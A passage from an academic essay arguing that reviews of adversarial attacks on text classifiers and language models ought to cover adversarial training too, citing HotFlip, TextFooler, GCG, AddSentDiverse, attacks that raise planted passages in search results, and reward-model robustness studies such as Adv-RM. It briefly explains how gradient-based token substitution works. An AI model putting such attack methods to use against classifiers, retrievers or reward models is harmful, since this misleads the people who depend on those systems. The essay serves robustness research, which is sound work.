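The strongest objection to separating this defence from attack generation is that adversarial training itself contains an attack. In the revised version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues call Mądry and colleagues' formula, whose inner step is the attack, a universal framework that also accounts for other kinds of adversarial training. Nobody can judge the outer step, which trains the model, without knowing how well the inner step searches for adversarial examples.

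Separating attacks from defences can be awkward, as Zhang and colleagues' survey shows in its treatment of one malware detector. The detector reads a program as a list of zeros and ones, each marking whether the program has a certain feature. Its developers designed four ways to change the list without breaking the program, and used the same set of permitted changes in adversarial training. The survey describes the four methods among the attacks, with a single sentence about making the detector more robust, and gives the training formula much later, in the section on defence. A reader has to find both passages to understand how the detector works.

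Separation can also hide why researchers invented an attack. AddSentDiverse, for example, addressed the two weaknesses of Jia and Liang's training examples by placing the misleading sentence in random positions and drawing on a larger set of fake answers. Huq and Pervin report that training on AddSentDiverse raised the F1 score by an average of 24.22% across three models, compared with training on the original attack. They describe it as an attack, while the 2022 survey lists it as a form of adversarial training. Both descriptions are correct, because its developers improved the attack in order to improve the defence.

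Some generation methods exist only for training. Zhang and colleagues' defence section describes one that writes new examples for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. It replaces words with more general or more specific ones, adds negations, and uses a neural network to write whole new sentences. The generator and the model train together. A review of generation that left out defence entirely could easily miss this system, even though it generates text.

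Attacks and defences also depend on each other in testing. Researchers can measure a defence's protection only by attacking the classifier, unless they use certificates or estimates such as the CLEVER score. An attack's success against undefended classifiers can also be a poor guide to its success against defended ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC looked about equally strong until training with the text generator stopped HotFlip almost completely and barely weakened the other two. This difference would not appear in a review that reported only attacks on undefended classifiers.

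In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber and colleagues similarly criticise researchers for dividing the field by application and by attack. HotFlip, for example, began as an attack on classifiers, and GCG became known as an attack on generative models, but both use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Researchers who treat them as unrelated may build a defence that stops one attack but not another. Tamber and colleagues found no earlier work that had trained retrieval models against this kind of attack, although other researchers had already used it to raise planted passages in search results.

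Tamber and colleagues find the same problem in research on reward models. RRM trains on unrelated answers, ReWordBench suggests giving paraphrases similar scores, and Adv-RM trains a language model to write poor answers that score highly. Tamber and colleagues report that none of the three projects tested whether its training protects against standard attacks, so the papers don't show which gives the broadest protection.

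This argument counts against a review of defences that names the attack in each test without explaining how it works, because readers can't tell whether five attacks represent five kinds of threat or one. It doesn't directly count against a review that covers only attacks. Roth and colleagues' scheme breaks attacks into their parts, so readers can see when two attacks with different names share a search method or a source of substitutes. That helps a developer choose a varied set of attacks for training and testing, even though the survey mentions neither use.

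### What readers of a separate review still need

Limits on length and subject can justify a review of attacks alone. Reviewers who leave out adversarial training for this reason should say so, as Zhang and colleagues do for the papers they omit. Otherwise a newcomer may conclude that the defence doesn't exist or doesn't work. Reviewers should also say which of their judgements about attacks apply to training, since a method that produces convincing text may be too slow for training or produce too many wrong labels.

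Three facts about each attack would cover most of what a developer needs: how long it takes to generate an example, how often readers still give the altered text its original label, and how well the attack works on a classifier trained to resist it. The experiments described earlier already provide all three for TextFooler. If nobody has tested an attack on such a classifier, a reviewer can say so briefly.

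A review of defences needs the matching details about the attack behind each reported gain. It should also separate studies designed to test a defence from attack papers that end with a short retraining experiment. Otherwise, a long list of papers can make the evidence for adversarial training look much stronger than it is.
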